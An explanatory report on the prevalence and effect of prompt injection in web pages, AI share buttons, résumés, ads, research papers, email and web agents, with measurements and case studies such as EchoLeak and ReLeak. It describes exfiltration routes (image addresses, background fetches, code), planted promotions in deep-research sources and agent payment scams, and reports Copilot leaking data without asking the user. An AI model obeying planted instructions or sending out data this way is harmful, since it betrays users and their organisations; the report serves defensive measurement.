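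Bing first banned prompt injection on web pages in July 2024, with demotion or removal from its results as the penalty, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024). Microsoft rewrote the guidelines in February 2026. Search Engine Journal reports that they now recognise GEO by name and advise sites to state facts directly, keep each page to one topic and put the essentials near the top. They also have a full section against prompt injection and treat language engineered to trigger citations as abuse. The rule on citations is hard to apply because anyone who follows the advice on being cited is also, in a sense, writing to trigger citations.

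Google's definition of spam includes attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search engine. PPC Land (2026) dates this wording to May 2026 and describes it as a clarification of existing rules. Google also bans text hidden from human visitors, which would cover the spa's page. The betting site's footer was visible, so only the broader rule against manipulation would apply.

People disagree more about the buttons. Casey Markee, a search consultant who works with food bloggers, argues in Search Engine Land that a visible button is closer to a bookmark than to an injection, because the reader chooses to click it. Markee defends one recipe site's button, which asks the assistant to summarise a page and associate the site with expertise in air-fryer cod. Some requests that Microsoft lists as poisoning have nearly the same wording.

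The label on the button seems to matter more than the wording of the prompt. Someone who clicks "Remember this site" has asked for that, but someone who clicks "Summarize" has agreed only to a summary, so the request to remember is the company's instruction, sent in the user's name. An earlier Search Engine Journal article on the buttons raised this objection, noting that nothing in the link warned readers about the change to their assistant's memory.

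Markee replies that readers can see the prompt and edit or ignore it. Reflectiz reports that the prompt runs immediately in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without confirmation. This conflicts with *Share to AI*, which describes a warning banner in Claude. The behaviour may have changed over time or differ between accounts. If the prompt runs immediately, readers have little chance to refuse the part they didn't ask for.

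### Do the answers change?

Microsoft gives no measurements of how the buttons affect answers. It says their effectiveness varied by assistant and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier, as it continued to add protections to Copilot. This suggests that some attempts once worked, but it doesn't show how many did or how other assistants respond now.

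The earlier Search Engine Journal article describes a test on a ChatGPT account that had no planted memory, in which the promoted site did not appear as a source. The article concludes that the method may work, but only for the person who clicked. That is plausible, since memory belongs to a single user. However, the test was informal and does not show what would happen in an account that had saved the planted memory.

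Traffic figures are also inconclusive. Search Engine Land reports that visits from ChatGPT to one food blog, Leite's Culinaria, rose from 232 to 1,835 between two five-month periods a year apart. But in between, the site had added written summaries as well as AI buttons, and use of ChatGPT may have grown anyway. Markee sees no evidence that the buttons increase citations at scale. Readers mostly used them for help with cooking. Of 9,332 clicks on the four most popular functions, 5,416 were for ingredient substitutions and only 745 were for a summary.

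A user can't easily detect the effect by looking for a favoured brand, because assistants often recommend the same brands anyway. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) examined three assistants and found that, in at least half of the topics, each put its preferred brand or other entity in its top five more than 80% of the time. A proper test of the buttons would put the same questions many times to two accounts that differed only in the saved note, but nobody seems to have published one.

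The evidence on text planted in pages is better. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many searches and then write a report with citations. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems and found that the systems repeatedly retrieved the same pages, many of them on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where anyone can add text. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison group.

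The researchers then added a short promotional text to one frequently retrieved page. They altered only the copy of the search result that the agent received, not the live page. In one example, they added a 12-word recommendation for a fictitious Mexican restaurant to a Reddit result about food in Austin, which led the agent to describe the restaurant as highly recommended.

The search engine returned the planted text in 57–76% of runs. In those runs, 38–51% of reports mentioned the promoted name, with as few as 13 words added. Multiplying the ends of the two ranges gives roughly 22–39% of all reports, but the paper's abstract gives 38–51% without limiting it to those runs, so the overall share may be higher. When the agent received a whole Reddit thread, the rate was still 30–53%, although the planted text made up at most 4% of the thread.

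These rates are far higher than in the test by Khodayari and colleagues, where models followed injections in 1.6% of trials. The models, tasks and measures of success differ, but the kind of text probably explains part of the gap. Developers train models to resist commands to drop their current task. A restaurant tip in a food forum contains no such command, and it is what the agent was searching for. By the definition used here, much of this promotional text is false advertising rather than injection, and it may work better for a promoter than injection would.

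PPC Land describes a similar result from the software company Ahrefs, which invented a luxury paperweight maker and spread conflicting stories about it online. Almost all of the eight AI platforms tested repeated made-up details, even though the brand's official FAQ contradicted them. A critic at Search Engine Journal disputed the conclusions Ahrefs drew. An invented brand is an easy target for false stories because it has no customers or press coverage to counter them.

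Zhang and colleagues did not run the full attack on commercial products because that would have required poisoning the live web. But they found that 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research pointed to user-written pages, so the product has some exposure to planted text. In another simulation, with 460 risky questions about dietary supplements, altering one page led the open agents to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

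Promoters are already trying this on real sites. 404 Media reports that Reddit moderators and Wikipedia editors have noticed a flood of brand promotion aimed at AI answers. After early publicity about the Cornell work, the moderators of a subreddit on medical supplements recognised that it was a target and changed how they moderate it. Developers have no easy fix. Zhang and colleagues found that excluding user-written pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse, and that simple filters could not reliably distinguish planted recommendations from ordinary ones.

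## AI systems that screen applicants, advertisements and papers

Job applicants, advertisers seeking approval for an ad and researchers submitting a paper send their text straight to the organisation whose software will judge it, whereas a company that plants a recommendation on the web has to hope that somebody's assistant finds it. Applicants, advertisers and researchers also know or suspect that an AI will read what they write, and a single favourable decision benefits them directly.

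The chance that an AI will read a submission varies. *Entrepreneur* cites a survey in which 82% of companies used AI to review résumés. For papers, it usually depends on whether a human reviewer uses a chatbot. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the journal *Nature* in which more than half of researchers had used AI for peer review, often against the rules. At least one AI conference, AAAI, has given every paper an AI-written review alongside the human ones since its 2026 meeting, according to *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025).

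### Hidden text in résumés

The best measurement comes from hireEZ, which sells recruiting software. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 of its résumés for text that software would extract but a person wouldn't see, such as white letters on a white page. They then used a language model to separate deliberate manipulation from formatting accidents. The résumés came in two sets, one from hireEZ's candidate-matching product and the other from many employers' applicant-tracking systems.

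Two other companies gave figures to the *New York Times*, which Entrepreneur repeats: the staffing firm ManpowerGroup and Greenhouse, which sells hiring software.

| Source of résumés | Number | Period | Share with hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| hireEZ matching product | 83,277 | July 2024 to November 2025 | 1.19% |
| Applicant-tracking systems | 113,405 | July 2019 to December 2025 | 0.91% |
| Greenhouse | About 300 million a year | First half of 2025 | 1% |
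| ManpowerGroup | About 1 million a year | Annual figure | About 10% |

ManpowerGroup's figure is an outlier. It may include harmless leftovers from templates and file conversion, but those alone probably don't explain the gap, since only about 2% of hireEZ's résumés had any suspicious formatting.

Most of this hidden text consists of keywords, which are not injections in the strict sense because they don't instruct the software to do anything. More than 90% of the résumés that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues flagged contained only hidden keywords, such as lists of skills or phrases copied from a job advertisement. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before screening with language models was common. Explicit instructions appeared in 9.5% of the flagged résumés from the matching product (about one in 900 of all résumés there) and 4.3% of those from the tracking systems (about one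 in 2,500).

Even the lower rate is far above the eight pages per million that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, though the search methods differ. At the higher rate, an employer who receives 500 applications has about a 43% chance of getting at least one with a hidden instruction. This estimate assumes that applications are independent of one another, which is a safer assumption for résumés than for web pages because most résumés have their own author.

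Applicants may prefer hidden keywords to instructions because keywords work on more kinds of software. Many screening systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then compare those fields with the job's requirements. A hidden skill goes into the skills field like any other, but an instruction to recommend the candidate fits none of the fields and may never reach the language model.

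Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call their rate a lower bound, but their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false positives. A second, slower detector also found some real cases that the main one had missed. On the 62,029 résumés that both detectors processed, correcting for these errors lowers the rate only slightly, from 1.28% to about 1.17%. The number of cases that both detectors missed is harder to estimate. The researchers read 100 résumés that both had cleared and found no hidden text. But if 1% of the cleared résumés had contained some, a sample of 100 would still have included none more than a third of the time.

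In the tracking systems, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, reached about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. It also fell in the matching product, from about 1.5% to 1.0%. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Duke University's article on the study, describes the tactic as growing rapidly, with a sevenfold rise in cases between July 2024 and November 2025. Both can be true if the total number of résumés grew about tenfold. The software would then have read more résumés with hidden text, even though a smaller share of applicants were using it.

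Surveys give much higher figures. Fortune (2025) reports that 41% of US job seekers in a Greenhouse survey admitted to using injections or hidden text to get past AI filters. The US sample was 1,200, according to Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis*. Greenhouse itself found hidden text in only 1% of résumés. Assuming that people who hide text apply for as many jobs as everyone else, they would have to do it in only about one application in 40 for the two figures to agree. Some respondents may also have meant milder tricks. On the other hand, some applicants send hidden text unknowingly because it came with a template they downloaded.

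### Does it get anyone hired?

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text changed any real screening result, partly to avoid harming applicants. People make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions, so a higher AI score alone would not get someone the job.

Laboratory evidence suggests that how much an injection helps an applicant depends on the other applicants. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, added self-promotional text with no new qualifications to résumés and had language models rank the candidates. The text reliably improved a candidate's rank when the candidates were about equally good and few of them used it. When their quality varied more, it helped less on average, though it sometimes put a weaker candidate above a stronger one.

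Hidden promotion gives the greatest advantage when it is rare, because ranking is relative. If one of 20 people competing for five interviews adds the text, that person can move past several equally qualified applicants, but most of the advantage cancels out if all 20 add it. A measured rate near 1% is therefore close to the level at which hidden promotion works best.

### Traps for applicants who use AI

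Employers also plant injections aimed at the applicant's AI. Khodayari and colleagues report that application forms often contain instructions for any AI to include a particular word in an answer, which shows that an AI agent was used.

Nobody seems to have counted these traps separately. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,499 injections of this kind on 228 hosts, but that count includes forums, support chats and account sign-ups. The 48 injections promoting job candidates, on 23 hosts, probably understate how common the practice is, because most applicants upload their résumés to an employer's private system.

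The trap detects the use of an agent, which may not be what the employer objects to. An applicant who lets an agent copy an address and employment history into a form could fail just like one who lets it invent the answers. A screen reader might also read the hidden line aloud to a blind applicant, who could reasonably follow it.

### A scam advertisement with 24 attempts

There is much less evidence about advertisements, and it comes mainly from one page. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported an advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and made-up reader comments. Visitors who clicked the discount got a purchase button that led to a shop on another site.

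The scammer had also planted 24 injection attempts on the page, aimed at an AI system that checks advertisements. In the example Unit 42 reproduces, the scammer pretends to replace the checker's instructions, claims that a compliance team has already validated the ad, and repeats the desired verdict several times. The attempts were hidden in more than one way, presumably because the scammer didn't know which parts of the page the checker would read.

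Unit 42 calls this a real-world bypass of AI ad review in a heading, but the find is evidence only of an attempt, because no success against a deployed checker has been confirmed.

It is also unclear how common such attempts are. Content moderation accounted for 9.5% of Unit 42's data. If that figure is a share of individual attempts, and the total was about 250, this page alone could account for all of it.

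Scammers have an advantage over job applicants because they can learn from failure. Applicants rarely find out why they were rejected and usually get one try at each job. A scammer whose ad is rejected can change the wording and resubmit it, perhaps from a new account, until one version passes. Even a checker that resists nearly every attempt might eventually approve one. That mistake harms the buyers, who never dealt with the checker.

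### Hidden prompts in research papers

In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei* reported hidden prompts in 17 papers from 14 universities in eight countries, according to *Hidden AI Prompts in Academic Papers Spark Concern About Research Integrity* (Price, 2025). The papers were on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before or alongside publication. Lin searched the site on 7 July and found 18 papers with hidden prompts.

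Ten of the 18 demanded only a positive review. Three told the AI to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The last three set out a whole review, including which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. Much of the wording was identical. In the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), one author said the idea had come from a post on X.

Lin's count is a lower bound, since an author can hide a prompt in the version sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper. The 18 cases Lin found are mostly ones where the author forgot to remove it. Lin found no examples on four preprint servers for other fields, which may mean the practice was concentrated in computer science, or only that authors elsewhere were more careful.

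Later work has added examples but no reliable rate. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a tool for finding hidden prompts, collected PDFs of 22 preprints and 64 CVs that contain them. Its CV search used phrases already known from such prompts, so the results can't show how common hidden prompts are in CVs. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a review from September 2026, still cites the count of 18. Conferences could measure the rate much better because they hold the submitted files, but none seems to have published a count of prompts planted by authors.

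### Do the prompts raise scores?

The earliest tests gave conflicting results. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) put one of the prompts found on arXiv into two papers that ICLR, a leading AI conference, had rejected. They asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each paper with the prompt and five without it. The prompt raised one paper's average score from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, and the other's stayed at 8. The model also kept listing weaknesses, despite the prompt's instruction not to. Prompts the researchers designed themselves worked much better.

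Those scores were already high, so the prompt had little room to raise them. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found the same problem in a test with 1,000 reviews of ICLR papers. Simple injections raised acceptance to as much as 100%, but many models favoured acceptance more than 95% of the time even without an injection.

In the most informative test, Li and colleagues had 12 models review 898 papers from three past AI conferences. Each model reviewed each paper twice, once as submitted and once with a single hidden instruction to ignore earlier instructions and be positive. They then looked at the papers that scored below 8 without the injection. The results below are for ICLR 2025, the most recent of the three conferences. The last column is the product of the first and third.

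| Model | Scored below 8 without injection | Of these, score rose | Of these, reached 8 or more | Share of all papers lifted to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.7% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 74.3% | 62.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 8.8% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.4% | 35.7% | 25.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash looks the most vulnerable when only low-scoring papers are counted, but most authors would not have needed an injection to get a high score from it. Without one, it gave 87% of papers an 8 or more, although the conference had rejected about a quarter of them. GPT-5.4 scored papers strictly, and injections rarely raised its scores. Some of those increases may not be due to the injected instruction, since any change to a paper can shift a model's score slightly.

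The same model's response could also vary widely from one set of papers to another. GPT-4o-mini raised its score for 96.4% of the low-scoring papers from NeurIPS 2022, another AI conference, but for only 25.8% of those from ICLR 2025. In a follow-up test on Gemini 3 Flash, the wording of the instruction mattered most, and repeating it brought no consistent gain. If that also holds for ad checkers, the 24 attempts in the scam advertisement were useful mainly because they varied.

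None of these tests shows that a prompt got a paper accepted. A human reviewer may read the AI's draft critically, and other reviewers and an editor help decide whether to accept the paper. A hidden prompt's effect also depends on how the reviewer uses the AI. When Lin explicitly asked a model for criticism, hidden prompts didn't change its output.

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without giving it instructions. The September 2026 review describes a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI-review scores by an average of 0.45 points. A filter that looks for commands would miss this, just as it would miss hidden keywords in résumés.

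### Conferences that plant their own prompts

Conference organisers have since used the method on reviewers. ICML, another large AI conference, let reviewers for its 2026 meeting choose between a policy that banned language models and one that allowed limited use. It then hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling any AI to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew each pair at random from 170,000 phrases, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

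The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked every case. The conference also rejected 497 papers because the reviewers responsible for them had broken the rule. Since those made up about 2% of submissions, the organisers must have planted prompts in roughly 25,000 papers, more than a thousand times as many as Lin found with prompts from authors. An AI that helped review for ICML in 2026 was therefore much more likely to encounter a prompt from the organisers than one from an author.

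In the organisers' tests, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Like the restaurant tip planted in a food forum, the text fits the task, because including two ordinary phrases doesn't conflict with writing a review.

The 1% figure is a poor estimate of how many reviewers used AI. The method mostly catches people who paste a paper into an AI and copy out the answer, and the trap was publicly known for almost the whole review period. Anyone who rewrote the answer or removed the prompt would have escaped detection.

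NeurIPS used similar prompts in 2026, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist, found one in a paper and initially rejected the paper, believing its authors had planted the prompt. Auer withdrew the objection after finding a prompt in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise individual papers, but a reviewer who never asked might have done so. Auer also argued that using such traps treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, said researchers there had shown overwhelming support.

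Some authors have defended their own prompts as traps for lazy reviewers. Lin rejects this defense because the prompts asked for praise. A genuine trap would ask for something that exposes the AI without helping the author, such as a review of a completely different paper. Unlike ICML's neutral phrases, the prompts in all 18 papers fail this test.

### Detection and penalties

| | Résumés | Advertisements | Papers |
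|---|---|---|---|
| Usual sender | Job applicants, a few of them unknowingly | Scammers | Researchers |
| Gain from one success | A better chance of an interview | Access to many potential victims | A better chance of publication |
| Who loses | Better-qualified rivals and the employer | People who buy from the scammer | Other authors and readers |
| Ease of detection | Fairly easy in a submitted file | Harder, because a web page can change after review | Fairly easy in a submitted file |
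| Penalty if caught | Probably rejection for that job | Probably removal of the ad or account | Rejection, and possibly a finding of misconduct |

The easiest way to find hidden text is to compare what software extracts from a document with what a person would see. The main detector in the hireEZ study does this for about $0.0001 per résumé, or $20 for the whole collection. On the same résumés, two general-purpose injection detectors caught only 5% and 7% of the manipulated ones, largely because they look for commands and most of the hidden text was keywords. A third caught 87%, but fewer than 1% of the résumés it flagged had been manipulated, which is no better than picking résumés at random.

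Researchers have the most to lose from being caught because they submit under their own names and depend on their reputations. ICLR's 2026 rules class hidden instructions to an AI as research misconduct, according to Li and colleagues, and an author told the Blog of the APA that a major conference had rejected a submission for containing one. A job applicant who is caught probably loses one application, though Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that fear of being caught helps to explain why the rate has fallen since 2024. Scammers have little reason to fear being caught because they can easily open new accounts.

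## Email assistants: anyone can write to the inbox

An email assistant will read text from anyone who has its user's address, whereas applicants, advertisers and researchers have to submit something before a screening system reads their text. Irarrázaval's test agent received 4,000 emails in three days from senders who needed only an address posted on Hacker News.

Email works well for both broad and targeted attacks. An attacker can cheaply send the same injection to a million people, or write one message to a finance director whose name is on the company's website. Someone who plants text on a web page can't target people as precisely, because the intended victim's agent may never visit the page.

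The attacker doesn't have to persuade the user to open the message either. An assistant with access to an inbox can act on an email the instant it arrives, according to an IEEE Spectrum article about the mail-filtering company Proofpoint. Other assistants read the mailbox when the user asks for something. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes how Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, does this. Microsoft's search system indexes incoming messages and attachments, including any text hidden from human readers, and Copilot uses that index to answer questions. An email could therefore sit unopened until the employee asks a question that leads Copilot to it.

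Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. The term can mislead, since the injection has no effect unless the user makes an ordinary request that leads Copilot to the message.

Shared mailboxes, such as an accounts department's invoice inbox, increase the risk. Companies often publish these addresses so that strangers can write to them. Copilot can read any shared mailbox that its user has permission to open, according to Office 365 IT Pros. If eight employees can open the mailbox, one injection could reach eight assistants, each with access to a different person's files.

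### Almost 10,000 attempts among an unknown number of emails

The largest published count of injections in email comes from Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's email security product. In November 2026, Touil reported almost 10,000 attempts in four weeks, or about 350 a day. According to Microsoft's customer notice *MC1422060* (2026), the filter looks for text meant to make an AI assistant send out data, reveal which tools it has or disclose its hidden instructions. The notice contains no counts, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have published the number of emails the filter checked, which is needed to calculate a rate.

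Microsoft's total mail volume can't be used to estimate the injection rate, because the filter protects only organisations with certain licences (Defender Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5), while the volume figure comes from an earlier year and a wider group of users. Microsoft (2025) says it screens 5 billion emails a day, or 140 billion in four weeks, which would mean one injection per 14 million emails. If the filter checked 1% of that volume, the rate would be one in 140,000. The filter also may not have covered every eligible customer for the whole four weeks, since Microsoft had planned to complete its release in early September 2026 but changed the timeline on 2 September.

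Ordinary phishing is far more common than prompt injection in email, although this comparison is also rough. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) counts about 7.6 billion phishing threats in three months, or 2.3 billion every four weeks. That is more than 200,000 for each injection that Defender caught. Even if the injection filter covered mail containing only a hundredth of those phishing threats, the ratio would still be over 2,000 to one.

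The count is also a poor measure of how many attackers there were. In a phishing campaign that Microsoft tracked in February 2026, the busiest sender domain sent about 30,000 messages in one day. A single bulk sender could have sent all 10,000 injections in an afternoon, though they could also have come from thousands of people.

Some of the 10,000 may not have been attacks. Security staff email each other examples of injections, and Microsoft's notice includes instructions for administrators on reporting messages that the filter has wrongly blocked. The filter may also miss injections with aims outside its list. For example, an attacker could tell the assistant to describe a fraudulent invoice as urgent without asking it for data, tools or hidden instructions.

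### How phishing came to look like 1.3 million injections

While developing its prompt injection filter, Microsoft searched email for a family of invisible characters that a language model can read but a person can't see. Most of the emails it found had almost nothing to do with injections. The characters had seemed a good sign of an injection because security researchers had popularised them as a way to hide instructions.

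The first version of the search flagged harmless emails containing the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, because those emojis are encoded with the same characters the search looked for. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches came from email security systems, mailbox providers and researchers forwarding or testing messages.

The search matched roughly 21,000 emails on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The increase was at least sixtyfold and possibly much larger, since the caption to Microsoft's chart puts the earlier level in the low thousands a day. Counting every match as an injection would have suggested an enormous wave of attacks on AI assistants.

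Microsoft looked at a sample of the matches and found no instructions to an AI. The sender had put single invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that a filter searching for the whole word would miss it, while the recipient saw an ordinary offer of a business loan. About 96% of the matches came from this one phishing campaign, which ran at high volume until mid-May and almost stopped at weekends. The trick seems to have helped little against Microsoft's own filters, because other checks, such as the sender's reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages.

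The hireEZ study of résumés had a similar problem because most of the hidden text there was keywords, not instructions. A search for a hiding technique counts everyone who uses it, and only reading the hidden text shows whether it addresses an AI. The November figure is probably not a raw count of invisible characters, because the search would have passed 10,000 matches within days even at its normal rate. It is unknown how carefully Microsoft checked those 10,000 messages.

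### One email for a person and an assistant

On 7 October 2026, Barracuda, another company that sells email security, published a clearer example of an attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the email resembled internal correspondence and had the same sender and recipient address. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on the sender's reputation.

The visible part was conventional phishing. It had a password-protected attachment and gave the password in the message, which makes it hard for security software to inspect the file. Opening the attachment would have led to malware or the theft of the recipient's login details.

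The sender had also hidden an injection in the message for the recipient's AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as genuine or urgent in an inbox summary, giving the attacker a second chance. Infosecurity Magazine reports no case of an assistant doing so.

This combination makes sense for a phisher because the email still works on people who have no assistant, and adding a few hidden lines takes almost no effort. An attacker who sends only an injection needs a recipient whose assistant will read the message and obey it. Injections in email could therefore become much more common even if no one specialises in them. If one phishing email in 10,000 contained an injection, there would be about 230,000 such emails every four weeks at the volume Microsoft reported for spring 2026.

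Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was, though it has enough data to estimate a rate. SME Channels' *AI-Powered Phishing and Stealth Email Attacks Surge Globally* reports that the company analysed more than 3.1 billion emails from January 2026 alone. Proofpoint scans 3.5 billion a day, according to IEEE Spectrum. Yet none of the large filtering companies seems to have published the share of emails that contain a prompt injection.

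In a similar example from Barracuda, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the AI to list a fake change to a supplier's payment details as a priority task in its summary. The assistant wouldn't need access to a bank account, because an employee who trusted the summary would send the money.

### What researchers have made Copilot do

Researchers have demonstrated more damaging attacks than these. In June 2025 Aim Security announced EchoLeak, a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with one email. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that the team had spent about three months working out how Copilot operated.

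The attacker sent an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot read it, collected private information and put it in the web address of an image. According to TechRadar, an attempt to load the image then sent the address to the attacker's server, where the attacker could read the data in its logs. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to techyes' *Security researchers found a zero click vulnerability in microsoft 365 copilot*.

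Much of the difficulty in such an attack lies in getting the data out. After EchoLeak, Microsoft restricted the places from which a browser showing Copilot's answers could load images. The same research team, now part of Cato Networks, went looking for other exits. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presented three more zero-click attacks on Copilot in December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains how each one got the data out:

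- Copilot put the data in an image address, as in EchoLeak, but Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched the image, so the browser's restrictions didn't apply.
- Copilot created a document containing such an address, and a Microsoft background service visited the address while processing the file. This worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
- Copilot ran a program that got around the limits on its network access and sent the data directly to an outside server.

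Any one of these was enough. The researchers also used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts, which may reduce the labour needed to find such flaws, although Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how long the work took.

Microsoft says that when Copilot detects compromised instructions in the material it retrieves, it ignores them. In the ReLeak tests, Copilot refused a direct command but complied when the researchers presented the same demand as a routine business requirement for completing the user's task. It sent the data without asking the user first. Planted restaurant tips and ICML's hidden phrases also succeeded because they looked like part of the task.

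Microsoft patched the three flaws between September and November 2026. No victims are known, which is somewhat reassuring, but an outside research team can see little of what happens in other companies' mailboxes, and a victim would have noticed nothing unusual. Cato sells security for AI systems, so it benefits when customers worry about such attacks. But that gives it no reason to play down real cases, since a confirmed victim would have made its report more striking.

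The attacks that security companies have observed are more modest than the ones researchers have built. This may be partly because of the effort involved, since few phishers will spend three months studying one product when fake invoices already make money. The difference may also come partly from how companies search for attacks. Mail filters find injections that resemble ones their makers know about, and would most easily miss an email that looks like a routine business requirement.

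### From summaries to sending and running code

Email assistants differ widely in their privileges. Each row below adds an ability to those above it.

| What the assistant can do | What an obeyed injection could achieve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a message | Make a fraudulent email look genuine or urgent | Barracuda's October campaign |
| Search the user's mail and files | Bring private information into an answer | The first stage of EchoLeak and ReLeak |
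| Trigger visits to web addresses | Carry that information to an outsider | EchoLeak and two of the ReLeak attacks |
| Run code | Send the information directly, if the code can reach the internet | The third ReLeak attack |
| Send email or make payments | Write in the user's name, forward files or move money | An agent that obeys an emailed request for a transfer |

An assistant that only summarises email is the safest kind, but the Barracuda email shows that it can still do harm. The user completes the attack, so the assistant's lack of privileges protects the company only if the user is careful. The user may also be less suspicious than usual, because the warning or request comes from their own software rather than a stranger.

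An assistant's ability to search makes theft possible, but the attacker also needs a way to get the text out of the company. If Copilot finds a confidential contract and shows it to an employee who already has access to it, nothing has leaked. EchoLeak got data out by loading an image, so it didn't need permission to send email. A company that checks only whether its assistant can send messages could therefore underestimate the risk, because features such as image previews and automatic file inspection can also send data out.

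An attacker can steal only what the user can access. In the ReLeak attacks, Copilot could retrieve anything the employee's account could open, including emails, documents and financial records. The same injection could therefore do far more damage in a finance director's inbox than in a trainee's. Greater access doesn't by itself make an assistant encounter more injections, but it gives attackers a reason to choose one inbox over another.

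### Stopping the message before the assistant reads it

An email passes through a mail system before it reaches an assistant, so defenders can check it first, which they can't do on the open web. Microsoft Defender classes the injections it detects as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them. Proofpoint also scans messages before delivery.

Filtering email lowers exposure through email by the share of injections the filter catches. The invented office assistant from the first section received an expected 0.2 injections a week by email. A filter that caught 90% of them would cut this to 0.02. The assistant's total exposure would fall from 0.4 to 0.22 injections a week, because it would still read the same web pages and shared documents. Email's share of the total would fall from half to about a tenth.

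A filter might reduce damage by less than it reduces exposure. Crude injections are the easiest to catch, and a well-trained model would probably have ignored them anyway. If the injections that get through are more persuasive, the model will comply with a larger share of those it sees than it did before. In the extreme case, a filter could remove 90% of injections and prevent no harm, because the model would have refused every one that was removed.

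A simpler measure, which Microsoft recommends against both phishing and injections, is to remove invisible characters before anything else processes a message. A filter can then recognise "funding" again, and an assistant never receives instructions written in those characters. Removing them does not stop an injection written in ordinary words.

Companies can also keep outside email away from the assistant. Office 365 IT Pros describes a Microsoft policy setting that stops Copilot from using external messages in its answers. Unlike the filter, the setting applies to messages that have already arrived and doesn't require the Plan 2 licence. It should also stop external injections that no filter would recognise, because it excludes messages based on their origin rather than their content. However, Copilot can then no longer help with mail from customers and suppliers, which for many employees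 is most of the mail they want help with.

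## Web agents that can buy and act in users' accounts

Web agents open sites, fill in forms and press buttons on a user's behalf. They have to read strangers' pages to do this, whereas a company can keep outside email away from its assistant. Some web agents can also pay for things, and some run in a browser where the user is already signed in to email, shops and social media. Several real websites contain instructions for these agents to send money. Attacks that reach the user's email and other accounts have so far come from researchers.

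### A fake licence key and a fake DeBank

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes the clearest case of attempted fraud. One website posed as the documentation for a Python package (ready-made code that programmers install), but the package was bogus. Hidden text told AI agents that they needed a $3 developer licence to clear an error, and the page offered payment by card or in cryptocurrency. Anyone who paid in cryptocurrency got a made-up key.

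This demand fits the agent's task, because a coding agent fixing an error often runs into missing keys and licences, and buying one can look like progress. The $3 price also seems well chosen, since it would fall below most spending limits and a developer who noticed it on a card statement might take it for a real fee. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the site could make money from people even if no agent obeyed the demand.

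Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar website. Judging by their names, the sites cover subjects including restaurant bookings, limited-edition trainers, visas and image rights. SC Media reports that the sites were also designed to get small payments from agents, for example to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis. Whoever built them was apparently trying out pretexts for several kinds of agent.

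The attacker brought agents to the fake documentation through search poisoning, which means manipulating a page to rank highly in search results. The page's code contained many phrases that a person or agent might search for when a package fails to install. In a second article, Zscaler shows the site among the top results for the package's documentation. This ranking was easier to achieve because the attacker had made up the package and faced little competition for its name. An agent would also need a reason to search for the package, which the GitHub repository might provide. Zscaler doesn't report how the page ranked for general questions about installation errors, where a high ranking would have brought in many more agents.

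Search poisoning also makes the rate of eight affected pages per million a limited measure of exposure. If 500 agents run the same search and open the same poisoned result, all 500 read the injection, however rare injections are on the web. Agents that never run that search don't encounter it.

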